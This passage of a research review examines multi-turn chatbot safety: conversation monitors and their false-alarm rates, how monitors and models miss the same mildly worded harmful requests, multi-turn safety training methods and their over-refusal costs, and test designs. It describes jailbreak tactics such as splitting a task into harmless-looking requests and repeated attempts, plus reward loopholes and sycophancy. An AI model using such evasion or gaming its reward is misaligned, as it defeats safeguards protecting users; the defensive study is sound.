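| Llama Guard 3 | Conversation and draft | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | Conversation and draft | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | User's messages only | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Small model trained on whole-conversation labels | Conversation and draft | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
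| TurnGate | Conversation and draft | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate has the best balance of the five. Llama Guard passed almost everything, even though it received the whole conversation. The model trained on whole-conversation labels caught most attacks, but did so by blocking far too soon. Access to the draft didn't help much by itself. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks with the draft than without it, although it also passed more harmless conversations. Most of TurnGate's advantage probably comes from training on labels that mark the exact turn.

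TurnGate still blocked about one in six harmless conversations. These were deliberately hard to tell from attacks, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but it might still block people with legitimate questions, such as chemistry teachers. TurnGate also did worse outside the subject it was trained on. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity.

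When the attacker could respond to each block, the attack success rate also rose with repeated attempts, from 26% after one round of five attempts to nearly 68% after five rounds. Shen and colleagues describe the monitor's added delay as negligible because the monitor is small, but they don't give a time alongside that claim.

### A monitor that needs no training

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, used instructions to a language model in place of training, so a developer can add their defence to an existing chatbot. At each turn, THRD rates the user's message from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation shows harmful intent and, in some cases, whether the chatbot's last reply might help someone do harm. In simplified form, the risk score is

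F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

where R is the rating of the current message and H combines the two judgments carried over from the previous turn. H counts in full when the message looks entirely harmless (R = 1) and not at all when the message is alarming by itself (R = 5). THRD adds a penalty if the score keeps rising from turn to turn. A low score leads to a normal reply, a medium score to a cautious one and a high score to a refusal. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation.

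The team tested THRD against two automated multi-turn attack methods on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. It reduced the attack success rate from 73–100% without a defence to 0.2–4.0%. In one test on Llama-3-8B, removing the judgment about the whole conversation raised the rate from 1.6% to 26.1%.

The models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. The larger drawback was the time needed, about 15 seconds a turn for Qwen and 22 for Llama on a single graphics card. Few people would wait that long for every reply in an ordinary chat.

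THRD judges a reply only after the user has received it, so it can be stricter at the next turn but can't take anything back. Once it raises an alarm, it refuses for the rest of the conversation. This permanent refusal helps, since the attack success rate in the Llama test rose to 5.2% without it, but it is also harsher than the reported figures suggest. The over-refusal test sends single messages, so it can't measure the effect on a nurse whose third question sets off a false alarm.

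### When dangerous conversations are rare

Most test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does, which makes detectors look better than they will be in use. The arithmetic is the same as for OpenAI's prevalence estimates, but dangerous conversations may be much rarer here. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector is right 99% of the time about both dangerous and harmless conversations. Among a million conversations, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct.

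In general, the share of flags that are correct is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous conversations that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. When p is very small, f matters far more than s. A detector that caught all 100 dangerous conversations would hardly change the result. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

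A second check on the flagged conversations can help. If it is also right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it keeps 98 of the 99 dangerous conversations and only about 100 of the harmless ones, so about half of the remaining flags are correct. A company can therefore run a fast classifier on every conversation and a slower one on those it flags. People can't do the second check at ChatGPT's scale. Digital Trends reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, the first detector would flag about 9 million conversations.

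How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. It might be acceptable to show a hundred unnecessary helpline banners for every necessary one, but not to send a hundred mistaken messages to people's mothers. An alert to another person therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which misses more real cases.

Predicting danger before it appears is harder still. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, represented each message as a point in space and used the conversation's path through that space to predict whether an attack would succeed. Their first classifier was almost perfect, but it had mostly learned to measure length. Failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the classifier caught about two-thirds of the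 successful attacks, and about 30% of its warnings were correct. Random warnings would have been correct 22% of the time, because that is the share of those attacks that succeeded. In real traffic, where most conversations aren't attacks, a far smaller share of the classifier's warnings would be correct.

### When the model and the monitor miss the same requests

False alarms are harder to accept when safeguards don't reliably catch the harmful requests that the model answers. Catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds no protection. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, each written in more and less explicit versions. Every monitor was set to flag 1% of harmless messages. For the least explicit versions, the catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high, depending on the monitor, for requests that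 Gemma-4-31B refused as for those it answered.

Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded explicitly but answered them when the wording was milder. The best monitor missed 153 of these, or 44%, and the worst missed 321. In the example of a model that answers 2% of harmful requests, a monitor that misses 44% of those would let through about 0.9% of all harmful requests, more than four times the 0.2% expected if the layers were independent. Combining monitors hardly helped. Karne tested pairs that flagged a request if either monitor did, and when a pair was allowed no more false alarms than a single monitor, none did better than the best monitor alone.

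Both the model and the monitors had apparently learned to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. After Karne retrained one monitor on the same requests in several wordings, along with matching harmless examples, it caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%. All seven original monitors used either the text of the request or the model's internal activity while reading it. A check on the drafted reply would use different evidence and may not fail on the same cases, but Karne's main experiments did not include one.

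A safeguard can also fail in use for reasons that no detector test would show. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. The fault could lie in the detector, its threshold, the review or the delivery of the alert. According to Steven Adler, a detector existed in Brooks's case, but its signal didn't lead to any action.

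Counts of flags, false alarms and missed cases from production traffic would help outsiders judge these safeguards. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a natural place for these counts.

### Privacy

Better detection usually requires more access to private conversations. A monitor needs the full text to follow a whole conversation, and it has to store information about a person to follow them across conversations. OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that turning off memory and personalization does not turn off safety features that may use limited context from earlier chats. A safety note may therefore carry over into a temporary chat.

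There is a good reason not to let users turn the feature off when the risk is to other people, because someone planning violence would do so. The reason is weaker for someone who is thinking about suicide and wants to talk without leaving a record. If people learn that a disclosure can follow them into later chats, some may stop disclosing, and the system depends on what they disclose. Limits on content and time reduce the intrusion, but users can't judge a time limit that isn't specified. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct a summary about themselves, which matters given the factuality score.

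Trusted Contact raises fewer problems of this kind because the user chooses to turn it on, picks the contact and can remove them at any time. But the need for a contact limits its reach, because the most isolated users may have nobody to nominate.

### Models that run without safeguards

All of these measures depend on somebody operating them. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can leave them out, and the developer never sees the conversation. Leaving them out can greatly weaken a model's resistance to attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the same two models that almost always resisted attack with THRD failed to resist at least 73% of the attacks without it.

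The objection is strongest when the user wants harmful help, since that person has good reason to leave the safeguards out. A distressed user is more likely to be using an app that someone else built. If the app runs on an open-weight model, the company behind it can still add a banner, a monitor or a check on replies, and a defence that needs no training makes this easier. The model's developer can't make the company run these safeguards, so their use depends on the law, the cost and the company's priorities. If nobody adds them, the user is protected only by whatever safe behaviour the model learned in training.

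## Whether training can make safe behaviour last

In post-training, developers have usually scored one reply at a time. Since 2023, researchers have tried to make its effects last by training models against automated attackers and, later, by training them on whole conversations. These methods make the attacks used in training much less likely to succeed, and often some other attacks too. There is much less evidence that they work against human attackers, in very long conversations, or after someone retrains the model.

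Papers on these methods usually count a user's message and the model's reply together as one turn or round. "Exchange" is a clearer word for the pair, because "turn" can also mean a single message, in which case five exchanges are ten turns.

### From single replies to whole conversations

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on safe conversations. Developers collect dialogues in which a model gave harmful help, replace the harmful replies with refusals or safe answers, and train the model to produce the new replies given the conversation so far. The training therefore covers requests made late in a conversation as well as opening ones. But the model only learns to imitate the replies, so if the dialogues contain few kinds of attack, it may learn to refuse little beyond those.

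Preference training adds a comparison between two replies to the same conversation history, one safe and one unsafe. The history might run to, say, the sixth exchange. Training then makes the safe reply more likely relative to the unsafe one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, uses these pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It teaches the model what to do late in a conversation but still evaluates each reply by itself, so a generous hint from the homework tutor in the second exchange may look perfectly good.

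A reward for how the conversation ends would count against that hint. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, write the training goal as

π_{t+1} = the π that maximizes E[Q(s_h, y_h)] − (1/η) × E[KL(π(·|s_h) ‖ π_t(·|s_h))]

Here π_t is the model at the start of training round t, π is a candidate for its next version, and π_{t+1} is the candidate chosen. The state s_h is the whole conversation up to the user's message in exchange h, and y_h is the model's reply to it. Q(s_h, y_h) is the expected reward at the end of the conversation if the model gives that reply and then continues as π_t would. KL measures how far the candidate's probabilities for its next reply have moved from those of π_t, and a larger η allows more movement. E is the average over conversations and exchanges.

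Nobody can calculate Q exactly, so Guo and colleagues estimate it. They take two replies to the same message, continue the conversation from each one to the end, and score the two endings for harm and helpfulness. Training then shifts the model towards the reply with the better ending, by an amount that depends on the difference between the scores. Suppose the tutor's generous hint leads to an ending that scores 0.2, and a question about the pupil's own working leads to one that scores 0.9. With η = 1, training is meant to multiply the odds of choosing the question over the hint by e^0.7, or about two. Because it continues the conversations, the method processes about a fifth more text than training on the last reply alone, by the paper's token counts.

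All three methods need attacks to train on, and a fixed collection stops being useful once the model resists everything in it. Developers can therefore also train a second model to draw harmful replies from the current version of the first. Over several rounds, the attacking model learns from its successful attacks, and the first model learns from safe replies to the same attacks.

### What rounds of attack and defence achieved

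In *MART* (multi-round automatic red-teaming), Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran such a contest at Meta. "Multi-round" refers to rounds of training, and each attack was a single prompt. The attacker and the target both started from a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, and the attacker was given about 1,700 hand-written prompts to start with. One reward model scored the target's replies for safety and another for helpfulness, and only replies that scored well on both became training data. A flat refusal to write an insulting tweet, for instance, scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, which was too low to qualify.

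After four rounds, the rate of unsafe replies fell by up to 84.7% as scored by a reward model and by 53.7% as judged by human raters. Helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable. The gap between the two figures is a reason to be cautious about automatic scores, especially since reward models were also used to select the training examples.

MTSA trains a target model against an attacker model in multi-turn conversations. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes a plan before each message. Guo and colleagues trained two target models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-chat, for three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, in conversations of up to five exchanges. The final attacker succeeded against the original Zephyr 74.5% of the time and against the trained version 23.5% of the time. For Llama-2, its success rate fell from 50.5% to 24.0%.

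Training Zephyr with MART's method instead lowered the rate only to 48.5%. This comparison favours MTSA, because the attacker came from MTSA's own training. The results on two outside attack methods are more persuasive, with success rates against Zephyr falling from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Zephyr's score on a test of general conversation barely changed, from 6.76 to 6.78 out of 10. The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. The paper's table shows fewer mistaken refusals after training, but its text reports a 5.62% increase.

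In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a system for generating safety training data, in which one language model plans a variety of attacks, a second carries them out, a third scores the replies, and a fourth improves messages that aren't working. They used it to generate 30,000 conversations of about five exchanges each, replaced the harmful replies with refusals, and released the collection as XGuard-Train. They then fine-tuned two small models on 14,000 of these conversations mixed with ordinary instruction data.

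After training, the same attack system's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.5% to 22.6% according to the paper's text, or to 52.2% according to its table. The table also lists a larger attacker budget for the 52.2% figure, with up to 50 plans and ten exchanges per conversation. If both figures are correct, the larger budget more than doubled the success rate against the trained model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 40.9%, while accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 70% to 63%.

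### Making the model judge the conversation first

Two methods from 2026 have the model write down a judgement of the conversation before it replies. They do this because ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, according to earlier findings cited in *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The model learns to open with a refusal, but if it opens any other way, it continues much as it would have without safety training. An attacker therefore only has to bring the conversation to a point where a helpful opening seems natural.

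ShallowDefend puts an explicit decision in that opening position. The model first writes a line about the user's likely intent, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. To train it, Ma and colleagues replayed scripted attacks of up to seven exchanges and an equal number of harmless conversations, and had the model respond to each one 16 times. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final decision was to refuse in an attack or comply in a harmless conversation, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then made the higher-scoring responses in each group of 16 more likely.

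Ma and colleagues had to close two loopholes. A model could earn the reward by writing only "refuse", so they required an actual reply. When one length limit covered the whole conversation, the model learned to write such long answers to the easy early messages that it had no room left for the hard ones, so they set a separate limit for each reply.

They also trained rival methods on the same conversations, so this is the most useful comparison of the four basic approaches. The table shows how often each model's final reply was safe, both on average across five tests and on the hardest one, a set of attacks written by people. It also shows how many harmless requests each model refused on XSB, a test of over-refusal.

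| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: safe, average | Safe, human attacks | Harmless refused | Qwen3-8B: safe, average | Safe, human attacks | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 75.9% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 59.9% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 39.4% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 47.1% | 36.5% | 84.8% | 70.9% | 53.5% |
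| Instruction to judge first, no training | 66.3% | 44.3% | 33.8% | 71.8% | 46.9% | 37.9% |
| ShallowDefend | 90.4% | 58.5% | 54.4% | 93.4% | 75.2% | 56.8% |

MTSA did no better than plain DPO on Llama and only somewhat better on Qwen, so a reward for the conversation's ending may add less than Guo and colleagues' own results suggest. ShallowDefend rewards only the final reply, and when Ma and colleagues spread the reward over every reply, the model became less safe. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, expect training on the last reply alone to generalize badly. The comparison doesn't quite settle this, because it used scripted attacks instead of the live attacker that is half of MTSA's design. Ma and colleagues also had to adjust several rival methods before they improved on the untrained Qwen.

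Telling Qwen to judge first, with no training, improved its average more than fine-tuning on safe replies did. But the written decision is essential to the trained version. When Ma and colleagues left it out but kept the line about intent, the trained Llama did worse than the original model against human-written attacks.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest of these results. It used live attackers instead of scripted ones, which send their next message regardless of the model's reply. Before each reply, the model in *TRACE* lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, rates the plausibility of both a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and scores the risk from 1 to 5. It answers fully if the score is low, answers cautiously if it is in the middle, and refuses if it is high.

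The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones that touched on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example judgements for it to imitate. A second stage rewarded accurate risk scores and suitable replies, and penalized a one-point underestimate of the risk twice as heavily as a one-point overestimate. The table compares the result with other defences on the same model, using seven attack methods and 120 harmful goals not used in training.

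| Defence | Average attack success rate | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| NBF, a separate filter that scores the whole conversation | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the X-Teaming data | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Reminders to be safe in the instructions | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR, which trains a model to reason about the safety of its answers | 31.4% | 53.1% |
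| TRACE, imitation stage only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

The same recipe reduced the average attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. It also did much better than either separate filter on Llama. Although NBF was built to follow conversations, two of the seven attack methods succeeded against it more than 85% of the time, while two others succeeded only 7.5% of the time. The judgements also take time to write, averaging about 250 tokens per reply in ordinary conversations and 520 under attack.

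### Attackers the model has not met

A model can look safe only because its testers use the attacks it was trained on. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData, an earlier set of safe conversations built with an attack method called ActorAttack. ActorAttack succeeded 79.0% of the time on the ordinary model and 21.4% on the fine-tuned one. But the training gave no protection against X-Teaming, an attack method new to the model, which succeeded 85.5% of the time on the ordinary model and 91.8% on the fine-tuned one.

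The X-Teaming data had a milder version of the same problem. In Miah and colleagues' tests, a different attack method, Chain-of-Attacks, still succeeded on 79.2% of the harmful goals against a model fine-tuned on the data, compared with 98.3% against the model without that fine-tuning.

TRACE held up better. Two of its seven test attacks were not used in its training, and their success rates fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. These attacks were still automated, and attacks written by people are harder to resist. Even ShallowDefend's models gave a harmful final reply in 25% of the human-written attacks on Qwen and 42% of those on Llama, even though nobody could adapt those attacks to the model being tested.

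Repeated attempts also still raise an attacker's chance of success after training. Miah and colleagues let a single-message attacker try repeatedly for each goal. Against the trained Llama, it achieved 11.7% of goals within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the first figure would imply about 34% within ten, so the sceptics' simple formula comes close. Training did make each attempt much less likely to succeed. Against the untrained model, the attacker achieved 90.8% of goals within ten attempts.

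Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that training an attacker and a defender together, so that the attacker keeps learning, prepares the defender for unfamiliar attacks. They report that the attacker develops combinations of strategies that nobody had shown it, which push the defender to handle new patterns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), however, reports that training the two together tends to make the attacks more alike, which may leave the defender weak against anything different. The attacker is rewarded for succeeding, so once one approach works, training does little to move it to others unless the reward also counts variety, as MTSA's does.

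*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), in which a single model acts as both attacker and defender, acknowledges that the variety of attacks depends on the initial harmful goals and the model's creativity. It adds that only long-term study can show whether the defence will last against future attack techniques.

### Conversations longer than the training

MTSA's training conversations stop at five exchanges and ShallowDefend's at seven, and X-Teaming's longest attacks have ten. But Salmani and Lewis followed models through 51 replies. None of these studies shows how the trained models would behave in conversations that long.

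The little evidence on length within that range is mixed. Rahman and colleagues varied the number of exchanges their attacker could use against the model fine-tuned on SafeMTData. The attacker succeeded 19.5% of the time with two exchanges, 92.7% with eight and 87.8% with ten. They suggest that very long attacks lose focus, but the percentages imply a test of only 41 goals, so the drop between eight and ten exchanges amounts to two goals. The rise between two and eight is too large to dismiss, and it occurred in a model trained on conversations of about five exchanges.

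TRACE's model became more cautious as attacks went on, answering fully in 97% of first exchanges and refusing in 76% of seventh ones. This is the reverse of the erosion Salmani and Lewis observed, and it suggests that a model can learn to use a long history as evidence of where a conversation is going. Selection may explain part of the rise in refusals, though, because some attack methods stop once they succeed, leaving the conversations where the model was already resisting.

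A longer test is informative only if the attacker can use the extra exchanges. When Guo and colleagues let their attacker continue to eight exchanges, it drew the most harmful replies at the third, and the replies became steadily milder after that. They explain that they had trained the attacker to succeed in the first few exchanges and that it couldn't plan much further. A developer who used it for a fifty-exchange test would get reassuring results even if the model being tested were no more resistant than before.

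### OpenAI's work on long conversations

OpenAI has access to much longer conversations, and its training also covers distressed users, whom the attack studies leave out. In October 2025, it described a five-step process. It maps out the kinds of harm, measures them with tests, data from real conversations and user research, and has outside experts review its definitions. It then post-trains the model and changes the product, and finally measures again. Much of this process depends on what OpenAI calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. The raters agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so they disagreed about part of what the model is supposed to learn.

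OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model before and after this work, scoring individual replies. The share of replies without disallowed content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations where users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% where they asked for instructions. It rose far more on two new tests, from 27.3% to 92.6% for signs of psychosis or mania and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which kept the starting scores low. A new model that failed as often overall, but on different cases, would also have scored better.

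The October announcement gives only one figure for long conversations, an estimate that OpenAI's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". OpenAI tested them on a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and selected because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure counts replies or conversations, and the difference is large. If 95% of conversations contained no failure, one in twenty would contain at least one. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only about 36% of conversations with 20 replies would contain no failure. Failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true share would probably be higher than 36%, but it could still be far below 95%.

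In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains from new training and written policies that teach ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. In difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI again gives no starting rates and does not say whether these are relative gains or percentage points.

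If they are relative gains, the missing starting rate hides how many failures remain. When a safe-response rate s improves by a relative gain g, it becomes s × (1 + g), and the share of failures that disappears is

g × s / (1 − s)

A 50% relative gain removes one failure in eight if the rate starts at 20% and rises to 30%, but three in four if it starts at 60% and rises to 90%. The 16% gain could even be the better result, since from a starting rate of 80% it would raise the rate to about 93% and remove 64% of failures.

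A model that improved by 50% can't have started with a success rate above 67%, or above 50% if OpenAI meant percentage points. Both limits are far below the 95% reported in October, seven months earlier. The May test was presumably much harder or counted success differently, so the October figure shows how the models did on one set of conversations, not how reliable they are in long conversations generally.

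### The cost in harmless requests

In Ma and colleagues' comparison, every method that made a model much safer also made it refuse more harmless requests. ShallowDefend had the best safety scores, but it raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB and from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest, an older and easier test.

TRACE started from the same Llama model and caused almost no increase in over-refusal. It answered 93.6% of the XSTest requests in full, compared with 92.8% before training. The most likely reason is that its training data included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. ShallowDefend's harmless examples came from a general collection of chats, and adding more of them reduced over-refusal only slightly. A model trained on attacks and harmless requests for recipes can separate the two by subject alone. To learn to distinguish harmless requests from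 attacks on the same subject, it needs examples such as a toxicologist asking about poisons.

The TRACE study measures over-refusal with XSTest and one other test, both of which consist of single requests. They can't measure how often a model refuses a legitimate question in the ninth exchange of a conversation about overdoses, where training the model to be suspicious of a long history would do the most damage. TRACE's model detected almost no signs of manipulation in harmless multi-turn conversations, but those came from collections on ordinary subjects.

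Another way to reduce unhelpful refusals is to give the model options between answering in full and refusing outright. In OpenAI's method, called safe completion, the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and answers the rest cautiously. If a man who has been describing his anger at a former colleague asks how restraining orders work and where the colleague now lives, the model can explain restraining orders but decline to help him find the colleague. MART's rule against unhelpful refusals was an early version of this approach, and TRACE's cautious answers serve the same purpose.

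Giving a model a third choice, redirecting the user to something safe, doesn't guarantee a better balance. Ma and colleagues also trained a version of ShallowDefend with this choice, using another model to judge its replies. On Qwen, it refused fewer harmless requests than the two-choice version (42.6% against 56.8% on XSB) but was less safe. On Llama, it was safer but scored lower for conversation quality. The two versions were also rewarded differently, so it is unclear how much the extra choice contributed to these results.

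Over a conversation, several partial answers can add up to a full one, as the homework tutor's hints did. A model trained to give safe completions therefore has to keep track of what it has already provided, but OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the method whether the training accounts for this.

### After further fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune an existing model on their own data, for example to make it write like their support staff. This changes the parameters that safety training adjusted. Ma and colleagues cite 2024 work by Qi and others on how fine-tuning can undo refusals even when nobody intends it to. The first few tokens of a reply are again the weak point, because the rest of the reply depends on them and a small change there can replace the refusal.

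The multi-turn methods might be more durable or less. The main results for MTSA, X-Teaming, ShallowDefend and TRACE don't directly show which, because the models were tested without further fine-tuning after their safety training. One experiment by Ma and colleagues provides indirect evidence. They made the models decide to refuse, then inserted the opening of a harmful reply to test whether the refusal would hold. The trained Llama resisted short insertions well and longer ones less well, but the trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained version. Qwen had the higher safety scores, so a model can do very well on multi-turn tests while its protection still depends on a few tokens. A company that fine-tunes such a model on cheerful support chats would have to repeat the multi-turn tests to find out whether the protection remains.

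## How conversations are tested and how far the tests can be trusted

A multi-turn test is harder to build than a single-turn test because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. Testers can hire people to write the user's messages, write them in advance, have another model write them, or take them from real conversations. Someone then has to decide which replies were safe and turn those decisions into a percentage, and both steps can change the result a great deal.

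### People who attack the model

Human red-teamers can change their approach when something doesn't work and find failures that nobody had thought to list, but the work is slow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, records about 100 hours of attacks by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, on a set of computer-security tasks, one of which the firm completed.

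Trajectory Labs also tested Fable 5.1, another Claude model, for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one case the model had only done something the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that each looked harmless, without telling the model about the overall task. Six of these attempts produced nothing that worked, and the other four worked only with the help of a second, weaker model. The number of successes is therefore 11 as reported, ten after Anthropic's review, four if the result had to work, and zero if Fable 5.1 had to produce it unaided.

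A test that follows one conversation with one model could not have found those four. But 74 hours of expert effort don't show how often an ordinary person runs into a failure. The same conversations also can't be repeated with next year's model, because the testers were reacting to this model's replies. Red-teaming is also a poor way to study slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, because a tester who pretends to be lonely for an afternoon won't become dependent.

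### Scripts and simulated users

Fixed scripts, like those in *TAF-MED*, are easy to rerun, and because every model receives the same user messages, a difference between two models' scores can't come from the user. But the user's messages don't adapt to the model's replies. Suppose the pupil's second scripted message thanks the homework tutor for its hint. If the tutor refused to give one, the message makes no sense, and the tutor's response to it is weak evidence about safety. These mismatches accumulate as a script gets longer. A published script can also end up in a model's training data, and a good score on it then shows little about how the model behaves in other conversations.

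A simulated user can respond to what the model writes. For the multi-turn tests in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic's policy experts described each user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages to match the description.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released openly in 2025, applies the same idea to almost any behaviour a researcher can describe. The researcher briefly describes a situation to test. One model, the auditor, plans how to create that situation, then plays the user and makes up the results of any software the tested model tries to use. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as sycophancy. In Anthropic's own version of this audit, each scenario runs for dozens of exchanges, and people spot-check the judge's scores. By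 September 2026, the audit covered thousands of scenarios, and Anthropic had added some modelled on real incidents, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

Simulated users allow testing on a scale that would be impractical for people. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published a mental health test in which 157 simulated users talked to 77 variants of AI models. The test produced more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each. A person who spent half an hour on each conversation would need 25,000 hours. Transluce could also use the same user profiles with different models, which is impossible with real users because no two of them have the same conversation.

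The main doubt is whether simulated users behave like people. The model playing a distressed user has been trained to be clear and cooperative, so it may describe feelings in complete sentences, accept advice readily, and never go silent for two days. Clinicians have given simulated users in tests of suicide risk mixed ratings for realism. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic with anonymized data about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Still, a 20-message conversation is very short compared with the logs Moore and colleagues studied, which averaged more than 20,000 messages per person.

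Like a human red-teamer, an auditor that searches for failures shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Real conversations with a new ending

Developers can test a model on real conversations instead of inventing a user. Anthropic took conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared through its feedback button, and had a newer Claude model take over partway through. This is called prefilling, and it makes the test harder because a model tends to stay consistent with the replies already in the conversation.

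The method is easy for a company that already has the conversations, but outsiders rarely have them. People who press a feedback button may also differ from those who don't. The conversation is real only up to the new reply. The user's next message responded to the old model's reply, so a tester who wants to continue the conversation has to simulate the user.

The opening replies came from older models, which sometimes handled the conversation badly. This test therefore measures whether a new model can recover from their mistakes, not how likely it is to make them itself.

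### Anthropic's results on three tests

In December 2025, Anthropic published results on how its models handle suicide and self-harm in single messages, simulated conversations and real conversations that the models were asked to continue. It tested the models without the Claude.ai system prompt. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
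|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Real conversations, continued | 91% | 73% | 36% |

On single messages (the first row), Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three models, appears nearly as safe as its successors. But it is 30 points behind Opus 4.5 in the multi-turn scenarios and 55 points behind in the continued conversations. Longer tests therefore reveal differences between models that single messages barely show.

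Opus 4.5 scored about 13 points lower on the longer scenarios than on single messages, but the drop can't be attributed to length alone because the tests differed in much more than length. The single messages in the table all involved a clear risk, while the scenarios varied in severity and urgency. The scenarios also tested more skills, including whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. A model could therefore fail a scenario because of clumsy responses that a single-message test would miss.

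Scoring whole conversations instead of single replies may also account for some of the gap. If each of ten replies independently had a 98.6% chance of being appropriate, all ten would be appropriate in 0.986^10, or about 87%, of conversations. That is almost exactly Opus 4.5's score, even though the calculation assumes that later replies are no worse than the first. For Opus 4.1, the same calculation gives 75%, well above its actual 56%, so something else must have contributed, unless its conversations were about twice as long. Anthropic doesn't give the number of replies per scenario.

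Which test is harder depends on the model. Anthropic describes the continued conversations as harder than the simulated scenarios, and Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did worse on them, but Opus 4.5 did better. Isolating the effect of length requires keeping the final request the same and changing only what comes before it, as the controlled comparisons of long conversations do.

The sycophancy results give a stronger reason not to rely on one test design. In audits with a simulated user, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, where lower is better. But when Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

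These low figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and didn't select for bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct. It attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasized pushing back, though its testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. Still, a model can do very well with a simulated user and poorly in real conversations, even when both tests are supposed to measure the same fault.

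### Results for the 2026 models

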